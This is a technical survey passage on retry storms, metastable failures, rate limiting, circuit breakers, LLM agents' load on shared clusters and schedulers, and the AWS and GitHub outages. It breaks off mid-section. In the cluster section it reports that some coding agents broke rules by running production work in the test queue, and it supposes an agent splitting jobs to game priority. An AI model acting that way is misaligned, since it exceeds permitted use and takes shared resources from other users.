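The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' attention to the problem but thought they overstated its novelty, since such failures were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. In control terms, the sustaining effect is positive feedback that moves the system to a new equilibrium and keeps it there.

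### An example with two stable states

Suppose a service has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and users send 800. Once the load exceeds 1,000, the service wastes effort on requests that will fail anyway, and its useful output falls to 400 a second. Clients retry up to three times. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the total load is

$$L = 800\,(1 + p + p^2 + p^3)$$

In normal operation nothing fails, so $p = 0$ and the load is 800. In overload only 400 of the $L$ attempts succeed each second, so

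$$p = 1 - \frac{400}{L}$$

Suppose a brief burst pushes the load just over 1,000. The failure rate jumps to 60%, and retries raise the load to about 1,740 even if the burst is already over. At that load 77% of attempts fail, and the additional retries raise the load to about 2,260, then 2,450, then 2,500. It settles at 2,514, where 84% of attempts fail and half of the users' requests fail all four times.

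This second state is also stable. The loop gain near it is 0.24, which means a small change in load comes back around the loop at about a quarter of its size, so disturbances die out. The service can stay in this state indefinitely, even though users are sending the same 800 requests a second that it handled without trouble before the burst.

To bring the service back, operators have to cut demand to 43% below its normal level, which is less than half of the service's capacity. If users send $\lambda$ requests a second, the overloaded state satisfies $\lambda(1-p^4) = 400$ and its load is $400/(1-p)$. The load drops to 1,000 when $p = 0.6$, which gives $\lambda \approx 460$. Charapko (2024) gives a similar hypothetical example in conference slides, with a capacity of 1,000, a normal load of 750 and recovery only below 500.

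Operators could add capacity instead. If an overloaded service always delivers 40% of its capacity, this one would need capacity for about 1,740 requests a second to recover, or 74% more servers. An autoscaler might add them, but an article from the IEEE Computer Society warns that scaling up during such an outage can make it worse. It recommends allowing only small automatic increases, with an alarm that brings in a person.

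A retry budget caps retries as a share of original requests. In this example, a budget of 10% keeps the load at or below 880, so the overloaded state no longer exists. The margin is small, though, because if demand rises above 909, retries within the budget can again push the load over 1,000.

The fall in output to 400 requests a second matters as much as the retries. If the service could reject excess requests using few resources and still complete 800 a second, it would recover by itself, even with three retries per request.

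### Metastable failures in real outages

Huang and colleagues searched over 600 public incident reports (Huang 2022, the slides for their paper). They identified 21 metastable failures at organizations including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and added one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable.

Retries sustained 11 of the 21 failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes and hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. In over 55% of cases, operators reduced load directly, for instance by dropping or throttling requests. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted over three days.

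These percentages come from severe outages that companies chose to explain in public. The reports were often vague, so the researchers had to use their judgment and marked several cases as only plausibly metastable. They also searched for cases partly by looking for load shedding, which makes its high share less surprising. None of their descriptions mentions an LLM agent.

### Models of retry storms

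*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that gets stuck even though its normal load of 5 requests a second is half its capacity. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The simulation raises demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns it to 5.

The server did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold 35. Clients give up after five seconds, and a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server spends its time on requests whose clients gave up ten seconds earlier and have already retried. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before the clients give up. The team reproduced the stuck case on real cloud infrastructure, using a service that slept instead of doing work. Retries' share of traffic was 20% higher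 there than in the simulation.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a server running close to its limit, receiving 9.5 requests a second with capacity for 10. After a 200-second spike in demand, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. The server recovered quickly when demand was throttled to 8 requests a second.

That is a cut of 16%, compared with 43% in the worked example. Google describes a much worse case, in which a service healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If the crashes leave only a tenth of its servers healthy, demand has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. An operator, or an agent acting as one, therefore can't assume that the service will recover once traffic returns to a level it used to handle.

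*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures are caused by components that each restore stability when alone but disturb one another when connected, and that the usual account describes only the symptoms. For example, a client resends a request to get it answered while a server works through its queue to empty it, and each makes the other's task harder.

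In their simulation, a server handles 35 requests per step, clients send 30, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. After a long enough surge, the backlog grew without limit. Increasing the wait between retries prevented this but slowed requests. Processing original requests before retries also prevented it, without the added delay. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that limiting clients to a finite number of retries doesn't remove metastability, and the worked example shows the same with a limit of three.

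They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers in a cluster kept oscillating. If they are right to call this metastable, a system can get stuck oscillating as well as overloaded, and an alarm that checks only for high latency could miss the oscillation.

### Agent code without limits

The worked example limits retries to three, but some agent programs have no limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 public Python projects for loops in which an agent could keep calling a model, a tool or another agent indefinitely.

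The program reads source code without running it. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common form, builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, and searches the graph for cycles. It selects cycles that repeat something costly or keep adding to stored data, then checks whether a limit covers each entire cycle. For example, a cap of ten turns on an agent doesn't cover an outer loop that restarts the agent until an evaluator approves its work.

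The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. All 68 lacked an effective limit. The missing limit was on retries in 17 cases, repeated tool calls in 16 and conversations between agents in 14. These three types make up 69% of the confirmed cases.

In one confirmed case, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the answer has the right format. In another, an assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. The conversation grows with every round, so each retry also takes more compute than the last.

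The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which is a lower bound. Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases by reviewing alerts from two other LLM-based methods and found seven more. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects that already had candidates, so the other 6,285 were not checked this way. GPT-5.5 may also have rejected real cases. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 64 of the 68 confirmed cases in one run and 60 in the other.

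The scan also misses loops in which the model makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, and it covers only public Python code. However, a confirmed finding means the code allows an endless loop, and is little evidence of how often one happens.

For retry storms, the bigger gap is that the scan accepts any effective limit, however high. A program that allows ten attempts at each of three layers would pass, yet it could send 1,000 requests for one task. The low count is mildly reassuring about agents that never stop, but it gives almost no information about how many agents could help keep an overloaded service down.

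### Backoff, jitter and budgets

A common retry policy, exponential backoff with jitter, doubles the wait between attempts and adds a random delay. Google recommends it for all automatic retries.

In the worked example, suppose demand jumps to 1,200 requests for one second. The service completes 400 and fails 800. If clients retry all 800 in the next second, along with 800 new requests, the load is 1,600 and the service stays overloaded. If jitter spreads the retries over ten seconds, they add only 80 requests a second, and the service handles everything.

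Backoff is much less useful once the service is stuck. The formula for load doesn't include waiting time, so with steady demand, backoff delays the retries but each failed request still returns up to three times. Longer waits helped in the case Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied because their clients were waiting for slow answers and retried indefinitely, so the extra time let the server answer before the next copy arrived. In the worked example, the attempts have already failed, so a longer wait only postpones the next one.

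A retry budget limits the total number of retries, but it also blocks some that would have worked. Suppose half of all requests fail for a reason unrelated to load. Allowing three retries per request would cut the final failure rate from 50% to about 6%. A 10% budget allows only one retry for every five failures, and half of those retries fail too, so 45% of requests still fail.

Some useful measures don't depend on how long the client waits before timing out. A server can keep its queue short and reject excess requests early, although it will turn away some bursts that a longer queue could absorb. Google also recommends passing a deadline with each request, so that every layer can drop work that no one is waiting for. If the deadline is too short, requests that take a long time to process will always fail.

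### Uber's error ownership

Retry budgets can also multiply across layers. *How Uber Protects Against Retry Storms* (Uber, September 2026) considers a chain of services A, B, C and D, each calling the next. If D fails and each caller retries once, C receives four times its normal traffic and D eight times. If each caller instead has a 10% retry budget, D receives $1.1^3 = 1.33$ times its normal traffic.

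That is a big improvement, but D could remain overloaded. If D is the service in the worked example, three 10% budgets allow a load of 800 × 1.33 ≈ 1,065, which is above its capacity.

Uber's solution is error ownership. A service marks an error as its own only if the error started there, and a caller retries only errors marked this way. When D fails, it marks the error, so C may retry. C then passes the error to B without marking it, so neither B nor A retries. With a 10% budget at C, the load on D is at most 880.

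| Policy | Load on D relative to normal | Load on D with 800 original requests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One retry by every caller | 8 | 6,400 |
| 10% budget for every caller | 1.33 | 1,065 |
| 10% budget, direct caller only | 1.1 | 880 |

According to Uber's *Driving innovation at scale*, error ownership stopped an estimated 9.5 million unnecessary requests during an outage in November 2025 and cut the average reach of a retry storm from 20 services to 2. The 9.5 million figure depends on Uber's assumption about how many requests services would otherwise have sent. The results also come from one company that could build the mechanism into infrastructure its services share. An outside client that ignores the ownership label can still keep retrying.

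### When the model decides to try again

An LLM agent can be such a client. The worked example shows what could go wrong, although none of the retry models above includes a language model that decides whether to repeat a call.

Suppose the agent's software library enforces the 10% retry budget, and the model makes up to three further calls after a failed one. The library counts each of these calls as a new original request, so each one increases the number of retries the budget allows. In overload, the model's calls reach the same 2,514 a second as before, and the library's retries bring the total to about 2,770. The overloaded state returns, slightly worse than before, even though the budget works as configured.

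Backoff has a similar weakness. When the library stops retrying and the model makes a new call, the waits start again from the shortest one. The model's response time, several seconds in the earlier measurements, spreads out its attempts, and because it varies, it acts a bit like jitter. But it doesn't grow with each failure as backoff does.

Serving original requests before retries also fails if the server can't tell them apart. A model's repeated call may have a new identifier and slightly different arguments, so it looks like an original.

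Error ownership can stop the library and the harness from retrying, but the model receives the ownership label only as text in its input. The model may follow the label, or it may switch to another tool that uses the same failing database. An instruction such as "do not retry when the service is overloaded" would probably help, but the model might not follow it.

The harness is a better place for the limit because every tool call passes through it. It could attach one task identifier to all of an agent's calls, mark those that follow a failure as retries, and reject further retries once the task's budget is used up. Budgets and priorities would then also apply to the model's retries. To detect retries made through a different tool, the harness would also need a record of which tools depend on the same service. HiveMind already handles retries in a proxy that several agents share, and such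 a proxy could enforce one budget for all of them.

Such a budget will sometimes block a useful retry. A capable agent should read an error message, correct a wrong argument and call again, but a limit that counts every retry would treat this the same as repeating the call unchanged. Google's advice to use distinct error codes helps, because the harness can then let the agent correct invalid requests freely and count only timeouts and overload errors against the budget.

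A cap on the number of turns is weaker protection. It stops an endless loop, but a cap of 30 turns would still allow many more attempts than the four per request that kept the example service overloaded. Keeping queues short and rejecting excess requests early, before they use many resources, works whether the extra requests come from a library, a harness or a model, so a service that many outside agents use should not rely on its clients' retry settings.

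## Rate limits, circuit breakers and job queues shared by many agents

A service can't control how its clients retry, but it can cap the requests it accepts, and clients can stop calling it while it is failing. Both measures work well for a single client, but when many agents share a service, they may all stop calling it and then resume at the same time, which overloads it again.

### A circuit breaker's three states

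In normal operation a circuit breaker is closed, as in an electrical circuit, and requests pass through it. When too many requests fail, the breaker opens and rejects new requests without sending them on. After a cooldown it becomes half-open and lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens for another cooldown.

In HiveMind, the proxy built by Agyemang and colleagues, the breaker opens when half of the last 20 requests have failed, then rejects requests for a ten-second cooldown. If the agents send 10 requests a second and the provider goes down, the breaker opens after one second, rejects about 100 requests during the cooldown, and then sends one test request. While the outage lasts, the provider receives one request every ten seconds instead of 100.

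A successful test shows only that the provider can answer one request. If the provider has regained less than half the capacity it needs, closing the breaker lets all the traffic through, most requests fail, and the breaker opens again. To avoid this flapping, HiveMind also limits how many requests can be in progress at once, and lowers that limit in response to the same errors that open the breaker.

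### Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

HiveMind sets the limit with a rule it adapts from TCP. The limit rises by a fixed amount while things go well and falls by a fixed proportion when they don't. If $c_t$ is the number of requests allowed in progress at update $t$, then

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(C_{\max},\; c_t + \alpha) & \text{if average latency is on target} \\ \max(C_{\min},\; \beta\, c_t) & \text{if latency is too high or a request fails} \end{cases}$$

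with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ by default. Suppose the provider can handle 10 requests at once. The limit climbs from 5 to 10 in ten updates, goes slightly over, causes an error and drops back to about 5. It keeps oscillating, but the swings don't grow, and on average the agents use about three quarters of the available capacity.

The rule also evens out unequal shares. If two proxies use the same provider with limits of 8 and 2, an overload cuts them to 4 and 1. Both then rise at the same rate, reaching 6.5 and 3.5 when the total is 10 again. The gap between them halves with every overload that affects both.

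HiveMind's version can lower the limit too far. Its published algorithm halves the limit for every error, so three dropped connections from one brief fault could lower it from 10 to 1.25, and returning to 10 would take 18 updates. The algorithm also treats slow answers as a sign of congestion. The default latency target for Anthropic's models is 3 seconds, but the median call to Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Held While Waiting* took 4.23 seconds. If the proxy measures latency until the answer is complete, ordinary calls could keep the limit at its minimum.

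### Agents that wait the same time

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once, made the main provider fail, and redirected all of them to a fallback provider that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 a minute, or 200 times the limit. The fallback stayed unavailable, and the proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

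The identical waits don't fully explain the lockout. If the provider counted only accepted requests, 15 would succeed every minute and all 100 would finish within about seven minutes. For the lockout to last, rejected requests must also count toward the quota, or the retries must exhaust something else, such as the proxy's connections.

Pandey and Singh replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter. Before retry $a$, counting from 0, a client waits

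$$t = \min\left(30,\; 2^a + U(0,1)\right) \text{ seconds}$$

where $U(0,1)$ is a random number between 0 and 1. They call backoff with jitter "necessary and sufficient" to fix the problem, but their final test also switched to a different fallback provider, because 15 requests a minute was too few for 100 conversations. Better evidence comes from Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, who simulated 100 agents against a provider with the same limit. Fixed waits failed there, and backoff with jitter worked.

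The formula still keeps the agents' retries fairly close together. It adds at most one second of randomness however long the wait is, and from the sixth retry on, every agent waits exactly 30 seconds. If all 100 reached that point, they would send 200 requests a minute, still 13 times the limit. Choosing a random time between zero and the full wait would spread the retries out better.

A service can also synchronize its clients' retries by telling them all to wait the same amount of time. HiveMind uses that wait time instead of its own random delay, but then releases the waiting requests a few at a time. A service could avoid synchronizing retries by varying the wait time it suggests.

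*FailureAtlas* also reports a retry storm after a momentary gateway error. A hundred agents retried at the same fixed interval and kept hitting the rate limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which runs a gateway of this kind, and their two papers give somewhat different accounts of what seems to be the same round of testing. In both accounts, ordinary retry code caused the storm, so the results would apply to agents only if their software retries in the same way.

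A rate limiter can also reject requests when there is no excess traffic. *FailureAtlas* describes a bug in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The gateway added one to a counter when a request started but sometimes failed to subtract it after an error. Once the counter reached its limit, the gateway rejected every new request, although none was in progress. Waiting longer would not have helped an agent, because a user had to clear the counter by hand. An automatic expiry time would also have cleared it.

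### Switching to a second provider

The storm in *ContinuityBench* started because a fallback moved all the load to a provider that couldn't handle it. Circuit breakers can cause the same problem between two providers of equal size.

Suppose agents split 150 requests a minute evenly between two providers, each of which accepts up to 100. One provider fails briefly, its breaker opens, and the agents send all 150 requests to the other. That provider rejects a third of them, which is too few to open a breaker with a 50% threshold. But if the agents retry each rejected request up to three times, the load rises to about 416 attempts a minute, 76% of them fail, and the second breaker opens.

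By then the first provider is idle and healthy, so the test request to it succeeds and its breaker closes. All the agents return to it and overload it in turn. The load can keep moving back and forth even though the two providers together have a third more capacity than the agents need.

This example depends on retries. Without them, both breakers would open only if the load exceeded the two providers' combined limit. Separately limiting the requests in progress at each provider would also prevent the problem, because traffic would return gradually and some would stay with the second provider.

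Switching providers can also increase the computation each request needs. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on agents running on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), reports that tool calls leave an agent's model idle for 50 milliseconds to over 30 seconds. During each gap, the cluster must either keep the agent's intermediate results in memory or recompute them later. A second provider has none of these results, so it must process the whole conversation again.

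### HiveMind's tests

In the incident that motivated HiveMind, 3 of 11 coding agents failed although the provider had enough capacity. This is weak evidence about rate limits, because none of the three reported errors was a rate-limit rejection and the fault may have been in the single network proxy that all 11 agents used. Even so, the agents probably failed because they ran at the same time.

Agyemang and colleagues then tested HiveMind in seven simulated scenarios:

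| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents failing without HiveMind | Agents failing with HiveMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 10 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Large | 20 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Very large | 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the incident | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Stress | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
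| Latency spikes | 10 | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With ten or more simulated agents, HiveMind cut the failure rate from 73–100% to 0–18%. The failure rate without HiveMind is inflated, because the agents were scripts that failed at the first error they received. In the replay of a real incident, 73% of the agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 27% in the incident itself. Agents whose own software retried even once or twice would probably have done better than these scripts.

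The team also switched off parts of HiveMind in the replay scenario. With only admission control, which caps the requests in progress, 9 of the 11 agents (81.8%) failed. With only retries switched off, 7 failed (63.6%). Removing admission control or rate-limit tracking alone made no difference, and removing the adjustable limit caused one agent to fail. The complete system had no failures in this test but two in the main one, so differences of one or two agents mean little.

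Most of the errors here probably had nothing to do with load, so the finding that retries mattered most doesn't necessarily contradict the danger of retry amplification. The simulated provider failed 13% of requests at random, and retries work well against random errors. An agent that makes seven calls has a 62% chance of hitting at least one such error, close to the 63.6% that failed without retries.

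HiveMind also sends every retry through the same gate as new requests, and its proxy tracks how many requests the provider still allows. A retry therefore takes a place in the queue without raising the cap on requests in progress. Ten agents retrying independently would have no information about each other's retries. The same problem would return if several HiveMind proxies on different machines shared one account, a setup Agyemang and colleagues have not tested at scale.

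One test of HiveMind used a real language model, Qwen 3.5-4B, running on local servers. All ten agents finished with and without the proxy, which added less than 3 milliseconds per request. Local servers queue excess requests instead of rejecting them, so the test did not measure recovery from a rate limit. No test combined real agents, their usual retry settings and a commercial provider's limits.

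### Admission, priority and fairness in a job queue

A research cluster has a fixed number of machines, so users submit jobs to a queue and specify the processors, memory and time each job needs. The scheduler refuses requests that break the cluster's rules, ranks the others, and starts them as machines become free. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), the ranking depends on how long a job has waited, its class of service, and its research group's fair share, which moves a group down the queue if it has recently used a lot of the cluster. The scheduler also runs small jobs on idle machines while a large job waits for enough of them, a practice called backfilling.

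Every way of ranking jobs has drawbacks. If a one-minute job and a ten-minute job arrive together, running the short one first gives an average completion time of 6 minutes, compared with 10.5 minutes if the long one runs first. But if short jobs keep arriving, the long one may never start. Giving jobs more priority the longer they wait prevents this.

Under ageing, a job gains priority as it waits, so an agent that cancels and resubmits a waiting job loses that priority. If the queue takes an hour and the agent resubmits any job that hasn't started after 30 minutes, the job never runs, and each attempt makes more work for the scheduler.

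A single agent can get results sooner by submitting duplicate jobs. In *Diamond Agent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) submitted identical jobs to several queues on four supercomputers, in 19 rounds with 83 jobs in total. Always using the same supercomputer gave an average completion time of 1,422 seconds. Diamond Agent's rule, which estimates the completion time for each queue, averaged 817 seconds, and choosing the shortest queue averaged 738. The fastest copy in each round averaged 281 seconds, so an agent that submitted to every queue and kept the first result would have finished much sooner.

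If every agent did this, they would submit about 4.4 copies of each job. Supercomputers that were 30% busy would then need about 130% of their capacity if all the copies ran to the end. Cancelling the other copies as soon as one starts would save most of the computing time, but the copies would still lengthen the queues. Other agents use queue length to decide where to submit, so they would act on inflated figures.

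Requesting too many processors or GPUs can also make a job finish later. In the same paper, a data-preparation job finished in 42 seconds with 64 processors. With 128 it ran faster, but waited 2,012 seconds to start. A training job finished in 58 seconds on one GPU and 345 seconds on four, again because of the queue. These are averages of two or three runs. An agent that measures only running time would learn to ask for more, but could learn to ask for less if it also counted the wait.

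Even careful agents could interfere with each other if they all use the same out-of-date readings. Diamond Agent's readings were about three minutes old on average. Suppose 50 agents each see 11 free GPUs on one supercomputer and submit a one-GPU job there. At least 39 jobs have to wait. Three minutes later the readings show a long queue, so the next 50 jobs all go elsewhere. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not be the best choice when tasks interact, and they didn't test a large group of such agents.

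### Agents on a university cluster

Zheng and colleagues measured how agents use Harvard's research cluster, using data on 1,611 users and about 7.1 million jobs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The 19.5% of users who ran coding agents submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU time.

| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time to inspect, edit and resubmit | 16.3 min | 30.1 min |
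| Jobs that finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs sent to the test queue | 1.07% | 0.29% |
| Same memory request after a job ran out of memory | 3% | 40% |

A new submission followed most of the cancelled jobs. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as trial and error, in which an agent starts a job to check a script, reads the first output, cancels the job and tries a corrected version. This is a sensible way to work, but sixty one-minute jobs need sixty times as many scheduling decisions as a single one-hour job. Fair share based on processor time would count both as the same usage.

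Some agents also query the scheduler about a job repeatedly until it finishes, which could create positive feedback. If 1,000 jobs are waiting and agents ask about each one every ten seconds, the scheduler receives 100 queries a second. If those queries slow it enough to double the waiting time, and new jobs keep arriving at the same rate, 2,000 jobs will be waiting and the scheduler will receive 200 queries a second. Zheng and colleagues expect query traffic to grow faster than the number of jobs, but they did not measure whether the extra queries lengthened the waits.

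The test queue could have a similar problem. Agents may prefer it because it is faster, and some broke the cluster's rules by using it for production work. Zheng and colleagues raise the hypothetical concern that if the cluster gave short trial jobs priority, an agent could split a ten-hour computation into 120 five-minute jobs and save its progress between them.

The memory figures are mostly encouraging, since repeating a request that has just failed is usually pointless. But if agents raise their memory requests after failures and never lower them after successes, the requests will grow over time and jobs will wait longer. The paper doesn't report whether agents later lower their requests.

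The comparison can't prove that agents caused these differences, because people who run agents may have different work from those who don't. It also doesn't show how agents responded to a longer queue. To study feedback, researchers would have to track both the queue and submissions over time, and preferably change the waiting time on purpose.

Agents would not need to query a job repeatedly if they were notified when it finished. Diamond Agent uses one service to monitor all jobs and wake an agent when there is a result. In two test runs, one with Claude Code and one with OpenAI's Codex, the agents stayed inactive for 37 and 84 minutes without asking about their jobs. Checking every five minutes would have taken 8 and 17 queries. The service also limits retries and can cancel a job it has already replaced, in case a supercomputer that seemed lost comes back with the original still in its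 queue.

### Language models that tune schedulers

A language model can also change the scheduler itself. The Linux scheduler decides which program runs on which processor, and it does this far too often for a model to make each decision. So researchers have models write or configure the scheduler, and ordinary code makes the individual decisions.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, first asked Claude Code to write a simple scheduler from scratch. One of three attempts succeeded, which took 33 minutes and cost $6. They then built SchedCP, which gives an agent measurements, a library of existing schedulers and a safe way to install new ones. SchedCP's code checks each scheduler for memory errors and for flaws that could starve a program, then runs it in a small virtual machine. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP installs it for a limited trial, and a circuit breaker restores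 the old one if performance drops.

With SchedCP, the agent made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as it did under the default scheduler. On a benchmark of response times, the agent's first choice did worse than the default, but after three rounds of feedback it found a scheduler with a 99th-percentile latency 2.11 times better. Writing a new scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. The team ran each case only three times and called the evaluation preliminary. The failed first choice shows why the automatic return to the old scheduler is useful, although the paper doesn't report how often that mechanism switches back and forth.

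In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write complete schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main program and background work. The main measure, which was 99th-percentile latency for most programs, improved in every case, by 26.5% on average. Average latency got worse in 9 of 90 cases, so a scheduler can improve the measure it targets while making another worse.

A model told only to speed up the main program could do so by taking processor time from other work. MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if background work keeps a set share of its normal speed, for example 85%. In the reported measurements, background work ran at 89.9% to 116.3% of its normal speed. On a shared machine, a limit like this also makes sharing fairer by limiting how much one user's agent can slow down other users' work.

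SchedCP and MorphSched mostly search for a good scheduler and then keep it. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) is closer to continuous control. It changes Linux settings for processor scheduling, power and networking while a program runs, and measures the result over five-second windows. A fast model proposes changes within 1 to 2.6 seconds, and a slower one takes 8 to 16 seconds to revise the overall strategy. Code checks every change before applying it.

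Across 13 workloads, TuxBot improved performance over the default settings by an average of 59.4% during tuning and 72.5% afterward. MLOS, the strongest tuner without a language model, made performance 33.8% worse during tuning. On two workloads, the tuners without language models overloaded the program for the rest of the session, but TuxBot avoided this. On the other workloads, performance during tuning varied by 11.1% with TuxBot and 25.1% with MLOS.

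This is evidence that a language model can adjust a running system without destabilizing it, and the models were small ones from the older Gemini 2.5 family. But a simple check would have blocked some of MLOS's mistakes, such as setting the minimum processor speed above the maximum. TuxBot also stopped making changes after 30 windows (two and a half minutes) while MLOS kept experimenting, so the figures after tuning compare a fixed configuration with one that was still changing.

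TuxBot had one program on each machine, and the background work in MorphSched did not adapt to the new scheduler. Neither setup included other agents that cancel jobs, send duplicates or ask for more processors when their work slows down. A direct test would run such agents on a shared cluster, first with a fixed scheduler and then with one that a language model keeps adjusting, and compare how much queue length and waiting times fluctuate.

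## How failures spread through several controllers

A large service has dozens of controllers, and when one of them acts on a wrong reading, the others measure the result and react to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and GitHub have each described such an outage step by step. The AWS outage happened in October 2025 and the GitHub outage in August 2026. No LLM agent took part in the AWS outage. At GitHub, agents had added a lot of traffic in the months before, but nothing published so far shows that they reacted to the outage and made it worse.

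### How AWS deleted the address of its own database

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The database was working, but its address was missing from DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the numeric addresses of its machines.

AWS updates these records automatically because a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for how to divide traffic among them. Another program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so that updates continue if one fails. That night, two of them got in each other's way:

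1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began updating a list of endpoints. It ran into unusual delays and had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of these to every endpoint.
3. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
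4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the endpoint disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The slow Enactor acted on a measurement that had gone out of date. Checking the plan's age again at each write would have prevented this if the check and the write were a single operation. AWS turned off both programs worldwide until it could fix the race, but didn't describe the fix. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists other questions that AWS left open, including why one Enactor was so slow and whether the race had happened before.

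GitHub had a similar failure a year later, on 7 October 2026. Its status report, reproduced in Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), describes a new machine that started with an old list of database servers and sent writes to servers that no longer existed. Engineers paused automated maintenance to keep that machine from regaining control. One maintenance task ran despite the pause and returned control to the machine, which caused a second outage less than two hours after the first. An LLM agent that reads a configuration once and then spends several minutes changing a list of services could also act on outdated information.

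### Why the AWS outage outlasted its cause

Engineers restored DynamoDB's address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the event lasted about 14.5 hours. More than 80% of the event came after they had fixed the original fault.

The next controller to fail was the one that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and checks its state every few minutes. The checks use DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 can't start new ones on a server without a lease.

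When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the manager tried to renew the leases on so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and it then queued new attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is a metastable failure, much like the simulated server that spent its time on requests that clients had already abandoned. AWS had no recovery procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the manager had a lease on every server.

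This recovery created a backlog for the Network Manager, which sends network settings to each new virtual machine. EC2 could start machines again, but many had no working network connection at first. The system that checks the health of AWS's Network Load Balancers put some of these machines into service anyway.

Some health checks then failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The checker removed them from DNS, then put them back when the next check passed. This flapping increased the checker's load until it slowed down, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in whole availability zones (separate groups of data centers within a region).

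Suppose an application runs in three zones, each able to carry 40% of the application's peak traffic. If the failover removes one zone at peak, the other two can carry only 80%, and a fifth of connections fail even though every server works.

At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy servers returned to service and the connection errors stopped. The failover rule treats a failed check as evidence of a broken server. This is reasonable when a few checks fail, but when checks fail across a whole fleet, the checker or the network is more likely to be at fault.

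AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. A 10% limit, for example, would leave the application above with 108% of the capacity it needs. The limit serves the same purpose as Envoy's cap on ejections. But if a zone really does fail, a load balancer that can't fully remove it will keep sending some traffic to dead servers. The limit also wouldn't stop the flapping.

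Other controllers removed capacity that AWS couldn't replace. From 7:04 a.m., the failing health checks led automation to terminate some of the machines behind Lambda, which runs short programs for customers, while EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones. Redshift, a data warehouse, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. The replacements couldn't start, so the affected clusters stopped answering queries. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB came back. Replacing a suspect machine helps only if a new one is available, and neither system seems to have checked for that.

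### GitHub on 17 August 2026

GitHub's outage started with an autoscaler that measured the wrong thing. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, from 13:28 to 21:15 UTC, according to the incident report from GitHub (2026). GitHub's monthly availability report gives 7 hours and 35 minutes because it counts from 13:40, when the status page first mentioned a problem. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests and about half of all archive and raw file downloads failed.

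Many of GitHub's services have a sidecar, a helper program that runs alongside each copy of the service and handles its network traffic. When traffic reached a new peak, a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaler didn't add capacity because its policy tracked only the main service's load.

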